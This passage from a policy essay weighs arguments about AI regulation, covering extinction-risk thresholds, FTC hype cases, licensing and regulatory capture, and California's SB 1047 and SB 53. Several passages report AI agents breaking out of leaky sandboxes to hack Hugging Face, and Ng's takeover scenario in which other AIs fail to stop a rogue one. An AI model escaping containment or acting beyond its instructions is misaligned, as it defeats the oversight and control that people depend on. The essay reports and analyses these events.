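The Metaculus employee also pointed to forecasts that change as news comes in. In mid-December 2021 the site's users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by late January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, when some commentators still expected no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The users had done well, but they were forecasting a few months ahead, about a kind of event with many precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that forecasting works in such cases.

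The most useful part of this defence concerns early signs. One person may put the risk of extinction at one in a million and another at 10%, yet both may agree on what would worry them more, such as an AI-enabled attack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the first thinks such an attack very unlikely and the second expects it, they can learn something from whether it happens in the next few years. A government can also use early signs by deciding in advance which events would lead it to tighten the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want policy to respond faster to new evidence, should have little reason to object.

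### Choosing a policy without choosing a number

A government often needs to know only whether a probability is above some threshold. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *r* the fraction of that risk which a policy removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* the policy's cost. The policy is worth its cost if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the threshold for *p* is *C*/(*rL*).

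Suppose an inspection scheme costs $10 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. If a government values each life at $1 million, the loss would be $800 trillion, and the scheme is worth its cost if the risk is above a threshold of 0.125%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 10% can both support the scheme despite their disagreement. A sceptic who puts it at 0.01% would oppose it. But if the inspections also prevented $9.5 billion of ordinary damage from hacking, the net cost would be $0.5 billion, the threshold would fall to about 0.006%, and the sceptic could support the scheme too.

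If a policy's ordinary benefits outweigh its drawbacks, it makes sense even if the probability of extinction is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, such as resilience, because they help even if the risk is negligible. This is a good test for choosing which policies to adopt first, but it is lopsided as a test for every policy because it ignores how much a policy would help if the danger were large. A city that applied it to flood defences would reject any that weren't worth building for their benefits in dry years alone.

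People already reason by thresholds without agreeing on a probability. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% judged the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Respondents did not have to share the same limit, but an official who wanted to act on the result would still have to explain where a sensible limit lies.

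A p(doom) gives the level of the risk, but a decision about a particular law also depends on *r*, how much that law would reduce the risk, which is harder to estimate. Another reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that climate scientists can at least describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable for ordinary commercial reasons. *r* might also be negative. If licensing makes catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, then a higher p(doom) is a stronger reason to oppose it. Two people who both put the probability of extinction at 10% can therefore want opposite laws, and more forecasting of extinction would not reduce their disagreement.

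The threshold also doesn't help anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. If *L* is infinite, the threshold is zero, and the slightest chance of extinction justifies any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. They are right to reject this reasoning as a basis for policy. But their objection doesn't apply to a 2% or 10% risk, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

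### Marcus and the difference between doom and dystopia

Gary Marcus supports strict rules for AI even though he thinks extinction is unlikely. In June 2023, a few weeks after asking the Senate for a safety agency, he told AFP that the existential threat might currently be "overblown", according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). In September 2026, he wrote that "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high" in a post calling for a boycott and a pause. He thinks people are too widely scattered, genetically varied and resilient for machines to annihilate, and that they would fight back and survive, though with casualties.

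The distinction between extinction and a smaller catastrophe matters less to the arithmetic than one might expect. If one counts only people now alive, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is a tenth as bad as extinction, so it must be ten times as likely to justify the same policy. If it is more than ten times as likely, it makes a stronger case for the policy than extinction does. People who care a great deal about future generations will reject this comparison because survivors could rebuild after the smaller catastrophe. But people can want protection against an engineered epidemic without sharing that view or believing that human extinction is a real possibility.

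Marcus's p(dystopia) is no better founded than other people's p(doom). He gives no figure and does not define "dystopia". Many people would count a permanent dystopia as doom, so by their definition his p(doom) might be high. A reasonable person could reject his forecast of wars started by disinformation as easily as a forecast of extinction. His concern about attacks on infrastructure is better supported, because such attacks have happened often enough, with and without AI, for insurers and engineers to study them. A legislator who wanted to satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's principle could begin with those attacks, without relying on either of Marcus's probabilities.

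## Company hype as a reason for consumer protection and for distrust of company-backed rules

False claims about what an AI product can do, or how reliably it does it, cost buyers money and hurt the people they use it to judge. Critics of hype therefore want consumer protection, which can include stricter enforcement of existing laws. A government can act against a company whose product does not work even if it has no estimate of extinction risk. Many critics also suspect that AI companies exaggerate the power of their models because they expect to gain from rules written around that power. This suspicion can lead critics to distrust new laws that the companies propose.

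### Systems that do not do their job

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that people debating AI ethics often make the mistake of assuming that the software works and asking only whether people will use it fairly. One of their examples is the auditing of hiring software. Auditors mostly check whether the software selects applicants from protected groups at a rate at least 80% of that for other applicants. They rarely check whether the people it prefers do the job any better, so software that chose people at random would usually pass.

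Raji and colleagues started with a public database of more than 800 incidents. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or data-driven failed and caused harm, and sorted the failures into four kinds.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The data cannot reveal what the buyer wants to know | Software that claims to recognise criminals by their faces |
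| Engineering failure | Developers use bad data or a bad design, or leave out a safeguard | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose makers had to discard two thirds of their records |
| Failure after deployment | Conditions or users differ from what the developers expected | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failure | The seller lies about the product or misleads buyers about its uses | Amazon promoted facial recognition to police at a lower confidence setting than it later said they should use |

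Only communication failures are hype in themselves. The others are faults that hype hides from the buyer.

A British case shows the harm such a fault can do. In 2014 the BBC found that some international students had sent other people to take their English exams. The exam provider, Educational Testing Service, used voice recognition to look for cheats and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, lacked the expertise to check the results but began cancelling visas. Experts later gave error rates ranging from 1% to 30%. If those rates are the share of "invalid" verdicts that were wrong, between about 340 and 10,000 accusations were false. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, only some of them by disproving the accusation.

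According to Raji and colleagues, a product that does not work has no place on the market, so regulators need to weigh benefits and drawbacks only for products that do. People can accept this without agreeing about the future of AI. But few products fail completely. The voice software presumably caught many real cheats, and much of the injustice came from officials who treated its results as reliable. Regulators still have to decide how many errors to tolerate in each use, which is especially hard for general-purpose chatbots. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reproduces part of this classification, notes that it is difficult to say definitively whether general-purpose systems work, because representative tests of them are hard to design.

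The 2022 paper also called the fear of losing control of intelligent machines "extremely premature", because machines would first have to work properly before they could become too capable. That was a fair comment on the benefit formulas and face scanners of the time, but it does not fit the AI agents that broke into computer systems in 2026.

### Software that predicts people's lives

Narayanan and Kapoor are especially pessimistic about software that predicts what individuals will do. Narayanan's 2019 slides on AI snake oil drew on the Fragile Families Challenge, a scientific competition in which 160 teams tried to predict how children in more than 4,000 American families would be doing at age 15, including their school grades and whether they had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables to work with, but the best models were only slightly more accurate than a simple formula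 that used four.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacle to accurate prediction is the unpredictability of people's lives. A child's grades may depend on an illness or a new teacher that no earlier record could contain. If so, a better algorithm won't fix the product, and an agency should have to show that a score predicts something before using it to refuse someone bail or benefits. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the software is worse than the judges and caseworkers it replaces, since they may be no better at prediction. But an agency that knew how inaccurate the software was might not have bought it.

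### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

The United States already has much of the law needed to deal with false claims. Raji and colleagues point to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, which can act against a misleading claim without proving that the company meant to deceive or that anyone believed the claim. It can also act against practices that cause substantial harm, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm and benefits do not outweigh it.

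In September 2024 the FTC, then led by Lina Khan, announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. According to Everything-PR's *What Is Operation AI Comply?*, the FTC has since settled with the makers of several AI products, each time applying the rule that a company needs competent and reliable evidence before it makes a claim about AI. One of the companies that settled, Workado, advertised its software as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text. The FTC put the true figure at 53%, barely better than chance, according to the law firm Benesch. Workado paid no penalty but has to notify its customers and accept monitoring.

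In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review earlier actions that conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to AI, but the cases continued (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). In May 2026 the FTC acted against Cox Media Group, which had wanted customers to believe that it could target advertisements using what people said near their devices (Gordon and Lawrence, 2026, *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims*). A month earlier, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told Congress that such cases encourage "growth in the AI market" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Even a government that wants more AI has a reason to bring them, because honest companies lose customers to dishonest ones.

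The penalties can be very small. In March 2026 the FTC settled with Air AI, which it had accused of misleading entrepreneurs about how much they would earn by using its services. The FTC said the scheme had brought in millions of dollars. The settlement bans the company from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, but Air AI's operators could not pay it, so they owe only $50,000, according to CFO Dive.

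Deceptive advertising law also protects a product's buyers better than the people they use it on. A school that buys a bad detector of AI writing can complain about the advertising, but a student the school wrongly accuses of cheating did not buy the detector. Raji and colleagues mention other laws that may help, such as the rule that a hiring tool that disadvantages a protected group must at least predict what it claims to predict.

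None of the companies in these cases builds frontier models. The makers of frontier models often exaggerate in ways that are harder to prosecute, by talking about the future. The FTC can test whether a detector is 98% accurate. It cannot test Sam Altman's warning of September 2026 that OpenAI's next models were "going to be sobering for everybody", which Barrett (2026) quotes in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*

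### Altman's licence and the companies it would protect

At the Senate hearing of May 2023, Altman made the best-known company proposal for regulating AI. He told the senators that AI could do significant harm to the world, and he proposed a licensing agency that would set safety standards and test for dangers such as a model's ability to copy itself. Independent experts would audit the companies. He did not want the rules to burden small companies, researchers or open-source projects.

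Critics fear that such a plan would end in regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the firms it is meant to control. For example, a company might describe its product as powerful enough to be dangerous. Lawmakers might then conclude that only responsible developers should build such products, and officials might let the companies explain what responsible development involves because they know most about the technology. The licence would then require the tests and paperwork that the leading companies already produce. If these cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a rival with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. The rival would give up, and the leaders could keep their customers while improving their products more slowly.

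Altman's exemption would cover a start-up with a small model but not a company about to catch up with OpenAI, the kind of competitor OpenAI has most reason to fear.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered the proposal in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They doubted that anyone could enforce licences and argued that lobbying for licences could be seen as regulatory capture. Companies with licences could dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not know what the models could do. If most people relied on a few companies' chatbots, those companies would decide which opinions the chatbots may express and could influence public opinion on a huge scale. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have a mixed group of academics, companies and non-profit organisations build and evaluate advanced models.

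Regulatory capture is a real danger, but here it is only a prediction, since Congress never adopted Altman's licensing plan. He later changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that a heavy-handed system of government approval would be disastrous. Although he may no longer have needed a licence once he had a friendlier government, his reversal is odd if licensing was as valuable to OpenAI as the critics suppose.

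A rule can help large companies and still be worth having. Certifying an airliner is so expensive that few companies attempt it, but hardly anyone proposes letting uncertified airliners carry passengers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore need their other objections to licensing as well as the objection that it helps large companies.

### Marcus's answer to regulatory capture

Marcus also worried, in *Two models of AI oversight* (June 2023), that governments would make rules that "entrench the incumbents whilst doing too little for humanity". He complained that scientists were scarcely mentioned when Vice President Kamala Harris met technology executives that May. He still wanted the safety review he had proposed to the Senate, but with independent scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society helping to make the rules.

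Marcus told the senators he thought Altman was at least partly sincere. He also thought Altman's sincerity hardly mattered. As he understood it, Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models, so Microsoft's chief executive could race ahead however worried Altman was. A government has to make rules for all the companies, including those whose leaders are not worried.

Independent scientists may not stay independent, however. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, discusses a plan to place outside evaluators in AI companies' offices. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of the pay to eventually apply for one. Government scientists would face the same temptation. Marcus's remedy would probably require high salaries for the regulator's staff and a waiting period before they could work for companies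 they had inspected.

Marcus and the Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan agree about how companies might abuse a licensing system but disagree about whether a government can prevent it. Marcus thinks the right people can keep a powerful regulator honest, while Kapoor and Narayanan prefer not to create a permit that companies would want to control.

### Bender, Gebru and Hanna

Some critics of hype reject talk of extinction and still want binding rules. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote *The AI Con*. They describe people who fear AI and people who promote it as two sides of the same coin, because both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that it will be autonomous and powerful. Bender and Hanna consider the evidence for the feared disasters thin or even nonexistent. *What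 To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) repeats this passage.

Bender also objects to the term "artificial intelligence". In an encyclopedia article of that name, Bender (2026) traces it to a 1955 grant proposal that needed a label to appeal to a funder. The term now covers protein modelling, chess programs and chatbots, which have little in common, and success at one can make the others look more impressive. Lawmakers who accept her point would do better to write rules for particular uses than for "AI".

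In a *Wired* interview that Moskovitz (2026) quotes, Gebru compares an AI system that goes wrong to a bridge that falls down. She says people ask who built the bridge so badly, not why it decided to collapse, and that builders need permits. The permit in her comparison resembles Marcus's safety review, because both are forms of approval required before the public may use something.

These critics want demanding rules. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that the law should make companies disclose their training data and label synthetic text and images. They also wanted the law to prevent exploitative labour practices and hold companies responsible for their products' outputs. Such rules would apply to a company regardless of how capable its model was.

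Bender and her colleagues are less convincing when they call the evidence for dangerous autonomy nonexistent. In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. The newsletter recommends an essay that denies the models "escaped containment", and words like "escaped" can indeed distract people from the engineers who ran the experiment. But people can blame the engineers, refuse to say that the software "decided" anything, and still worry that it did something nobody had told it to do.

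Green (2026) argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype is a problem whether or not the claims are accurate, because it concentrates power in the AI industry and spreads AI through society without democratic control. Someone can agree with him without believing that AI is overhyped in any of the usual senses. If the models could do everything their makers promise, the case for limiting the companies' power would be stronger.

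### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in an essay published on 12 September 2026. Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him. According to Karpf, Amodei proposed mandatory outside evaluators at all frontier AI companies, common rules for companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Amodei told CBS News that the "exponential" growth of AI was a "warning sign".

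Many critics saw these warnings as advertising. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity must also be worth a lot of money, and Serazio (2026) made the same argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) complained that talk of a choice between apocalypse and salvation leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Albergotti (2026) offered a different commercial explanation in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggesting that a race to spend billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch.

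These explanations do not fit together well. If frightening talk attracts investment in larger models, a company gives up some of that advantage when it asks everyone to build them more slowly. Critics can find a selfish motive whether a company wants to go faster or slow down, so finding one does little to show whether the company is right.

Gebru gives another explanation in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview by Goodman (2026) and a colleague. She says executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that they can avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture too, but critics in 2023 feared nearly the opposite, that companies would seek strict permits to keep out competitors. Gebru thinks the companies want to escape binding rules altogether, and the voluntary White House accord of 29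 September fits her account better than theirs.

A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. A locksmith earns money by warning people about burglars, and burglars do exist. But if the locksmith would give the same warning whether burglary was rising or falling, the warning is not evidence of either, and a sensible householder would check police records. Amodei made a claim that is true and would also make a good advertisement when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

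Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of what people believe. Barrett argues that if Amodei thinks AI companies must slow down, he should slow his own. Karpf, who thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic to the public. Amodei could reply that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. That is a coherent reason to want rules that bind every company, but it also suits a company that is ahead.

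Legislators can judge the proposed rules without settling what Amodei feels. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Like Khan, he thinks the FTC could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Barrett also wants Congress to pass binding rules, starting with small, concrete steps against existing dangers.

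People who distrust the companies can therefore support strict regulation, and so can people who believe the companies' warnings. Futrelle (2026), writing in *The Nation*, calls for taking the danger seriously and regulating aggressively in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Lennard and Seymour say talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

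One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how serious it would be.

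Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

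This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes readers forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about governments. The participants read a few headlines, answered straight away, and could give every harm a high rating. But a Senate committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot spend the same morning on benefit fraud software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction and notes that the experiments do not show whether talk of extinction affects funding and the attention of regulators.

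*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another part of the claim, that fear of extinction produces hype and investment. ChatGPT may have caused all three by making people both excited about AI and afraid of it. The FTC kept settling cases about false accuracy figures and earnings claims as warnings about extinction grew louder, which is a small piece of evidence that institutions can attend to both kinds of danger. But its record doesn't show how many more cases it would have brought if politicians had cared less about superintelligence.

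The story about licensing and protected companies also assumes that people who think AI is powerful want stricter rules for it. In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how powerful they thought AI was and whether they supported AI policies, but their article is mainly about distraction. Even a strong link between the two answers would not show that companies benefit from the fear they spread, because voters who believe an executive's warning may ask for a ban on the product instead of the licence the executive proposed.

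## Weak AI as a reason for fewer new rules

If AI cannot yet do anything very dangerous, governments may not need special rules for it. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and David Sacks have each argued something like this. Legislators who write safety rules today have to guess which systems will be dangerous, and they will probably guess wrong if nobody has built those systems yet, or if engineers eventually build them by a different method. Meanwhile, the rules slow down people doing useful work. This argument depends on AI being weak, unlike Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to licensing, which would apply to very powerful AI too.

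### LeCun and the wrong kind of machine

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded the company AMI Labs. He has said for years that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave research alone. He thinks language models do not understand the physical world well enough to become truly intelligent, and that true intelligence will require a different kind of system that learns to predict what happens next in its surroundings. On this view, rules written for language models would not cover the systems that might one day matter.

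LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, where he opposed the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he said today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so that no superhuman machine could appear suddenly.

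Software is a large exception because it includes breaking into computers. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. LeCun told a reporter that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents had done what people asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents entirely preventable and thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

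If LeCun is right about the sandboxes, he has given a good reason for regulation. Governments often make rules against preventable accidents, especially when the firms responsible lack the skill to prevent them. The break-in also shows a gap in his distinction between uses and research, because a law that covered only finished products would not have applied to agents meant to stay inside a test environment. A rule requiring secure test environments would regulate research, as governments already do in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, but it would not tell anyone which methods to study.

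In Seoul, LeCun also said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. But jets must be certified, so someone who accepts his comparison could argue that AI should be too.

LeCun's doubts about language models are weak evidence about when dangerous AI might arrive. If language models are a dead end, somebody still has to find a better method, and LeCun founded a company to look for one. That could take decades, or it could happen next year.

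### Ng's motors and blenders

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the education company Coursera, compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a guided bomb. Regulators can work out what makes a blender safe, but not from the motor alone. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, submitted in December 2023, Ng used this comparison to argue against rules that judge a model's danger by the amount of computing used to train it. He thought that made as much sense as judging a motor's danger by its horsepower, since a large or small motor can go into a faulty medical device.

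Ng still asked the senators for some AI regulation. He wanted safe medical devices, fair lending software, compulsory transparency for companies with many users, and money for government scientists to estimate the risks. He also wanted the rules to become stricter as a product reached more people, and contrasted a chatbot that has 100 million users with a research project that has 100. Marcus had proposed nearly the same thing six months earlier. But the two disagree about whether a general-purpose model should need its own review.

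The motor is a fair comparison for an open-weight model, because the model's developer cannot see what people do with it. The comparison is less apt for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, because the company receives every request and can refuse some. It is also less apt for an AI agent, which, unlike a motor, chooses a series of steps towards a goal.

In his statement, Ng also estimated the chance that AI will exterminate humanity within a century. He put the chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves killing everyone at less than 0.1%, the chance that other AI systems fail to notice and stop it at less than 1%, and the chance that the first system acquires the means at less than 1%. Multiplying these figures gives 1 in 10 million. Ng offered the calculation to illustrate a method and admitted that his assumptions were debatable. If each figure were ten times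 too low, the result would be 1 in 10,000. The second figure is especially doubtful because companies train their systems in similar ways, so whatever corrupted one system might also corrupt the others meant to catch it.

The reason he gave for the first figure has little to do with AI being weak. He wrote that advanced systems were already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against that claim, though an agent that hacks a company is very different from one that tries to kill everyone.

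By 2026 Ng had changed his mind about one danger. After Anthropic's Mythos appeared, he accepted a "legitimate risk" that attackers would exploit software flaws before defenders could fix them. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) cautiously welcomed a White House executive order on the problem. The order required more work on defence and set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share their models with the government. It rejected formal licensing, according to CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. Ng still dismissed warnings of extinction, telling Bloomberg TV in September that they were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry spread them for publicity and to shape regulation, according to Constantin (2026) in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

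Ng's argument depended on AI being weak, and to his credit he changed it when AI got stronger. He still worried that a real risk would become an excuse for too many rules. Many American states, for example, require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money, which protects customers from very little and keeps small businesses from opening. He thinks having no rule would be better than having that requirement.

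The most serious example in Ng's *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) is nuclear power. Ng blames exaggerated fear of reactors for millions of early deaths, because countries burned polluting fuels instead. Caution can kill people, and a legislator who delays a useful medical model should count the patients it would have helped. But most people who regret the lost reactors would still want inspectors at the remaining ones.

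### Sacks and the missing take-off

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). Pessimists, he said, had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were good at different things. AI still could not set its own goals, and people had to prompt it and check its work. He concluded that predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

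Sacks praised the strong improvement in quality and price, and did not say that progress had been slow. His evidence was that no company had taken a commanding lead, though he said that could change. He thought close competition would spread power among several companies and make government control less likely.

That evidence counts against anyone who expected a runaway leader by 2025. It is much weaker evidence against people who expect a take-off only once AI can do most AI research, because they would also expect a close race until then. AI can also improve quickly while the race is close. And Sacks's argument is about control of the world by one AI or one company, so it gives little reason to worry less about misuse, since five companies with models that can hack a power grid may be more dangerous than one.

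Eight months after the post, Mythos "spooked the national security apparatus", according to The Week's *AI*, and the White House began to consider a formal review of new models before release. An open-weight model soon matched Mythos at hacking, so Sacks was right that the race was close. But he wrongly inferred from this that the government had nothing urgent to do.

Sacks has kept his conclusion. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). He lost his post as AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers in mid-2026. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, Sacks criticised the proposal as doomerism, according to Wang (2026) in *Tuesday's Tips*.

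### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that tested these arguments. SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could be shut down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

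The bill would have required companies to have outside auditors check their compliance each year and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the law, but private citizens could not have. The bill also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, the idea came from a progressive non-profit that wanted academics to be able to train socially useful models. The bill would not have required a licence or official approval before a model's release.

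Marcus supported the bill, even after amendments had weakened it. Its critics included LeCun, Ng, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and several investors, according to Fortune (2024). LeCun thought it was far too early to base law on fear of superintelligence. In May 2024 he wrote on X that people needed at least a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control machines much smarter than people.

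In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, published in June, Ng (2024) pointed out a different limit of AI, which was that nobody knew how to build a model that people could not use to cause harm. Users could retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and could trick even closed models into giving dangerous answers. He thought it unreasonable to hold developers responsible for something they could not prevent. Marcus treats the same fact as a reason to review models before release.

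When nobody can fix a fault, whether to excuse the manufacturer or hold back the product depends on how much harm the fault can do. Courts do not expect car makers to prevent every crash, which would be impossible, but they do expect sound brakes. In August, legislators moved the bill closer to that standard by asking developers to take reasonable care instead of providing reasonable assurance that a model was safe. Ng's complaint that developers could not guarantee safety therefore applied more strongly to the version he had read than to the one the legislature passed.

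Ng also cited Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that safety is not a property of a model. They made that point about AI in general, and Ng applied it to SB 1047.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting. He did not call AI too weak to worry about. Ng would agree with him about size and setting, but worry about small models is a reason to regulate more developers, which Ng strongly opposed.

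Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, to report on each new frontier model when they release it, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. It omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, annual audits and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

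| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers write one and follow it | The largest developers publish one and follow it |
| Unreasonably dangerous model | Developer may not release it | No ban on release |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Serious incident | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
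| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |

New York has since passed its own version, the RAISE Act, and in 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which brings back outside audits, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #170*. California's proposals of November 2026 would restore an emergency shutdown provision. Ng would rather have Congress stop states from limiting AI development. In March 2026 he supported a White House plan to do so, because one state's bad law could hold back the whole country. That is a fair worry, but until Congress passes its own rules, such a plan would remove most of AI developers' current safety duties.

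### Liability in place of regulation

Opponents of new rules often say the courts can deal with AI. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some modifications, are enough, and claims both President Trump and Lina Khan as allies. Trump did say that the existing criminal and civil justice system could catch wrongdoing. Khan supports Lind's position only in part. She wrote that current law has no exemption for AI, but also that the government should pursue new efforts "alongside enforcing existing laws".

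If companies are liable for the harm they cause, they save money by taking any precaution that costs less than the damages it is likely to prevent, and no official has to know which precautions work. This is an advantage when the technology is new and the company understands it better than any regulator. Liability also suits weak AI. If a hiring tool or a medical chatbot can do only moderate harm to identifiable people, courts can usually deal with that harm.

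Liability works less well when the victim cannot prove the cause. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write the software that shuts down a hospital. The hospital may never learn which model the criminal used, and if it was an open-weight model on the criminal's own computer, the developer has no record either. Marcus raised a related problem at the 2023 hearing, which is that a foreign government might spread billions of false messages that each do too little harm for anyone to sue over.

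A second difficulty is that the damage may be more than the company can pay for. Let *D* be the damage from a disaster, *d* the amount by which a precaution reduces its probability, *q* the chance that a court makes the company pay, and *A* the most the company can pay. The precaution is worth *d* × *D* to society, but when *A* is smaller than *D*, it is worth only *q* × *d* × *A* to the company.

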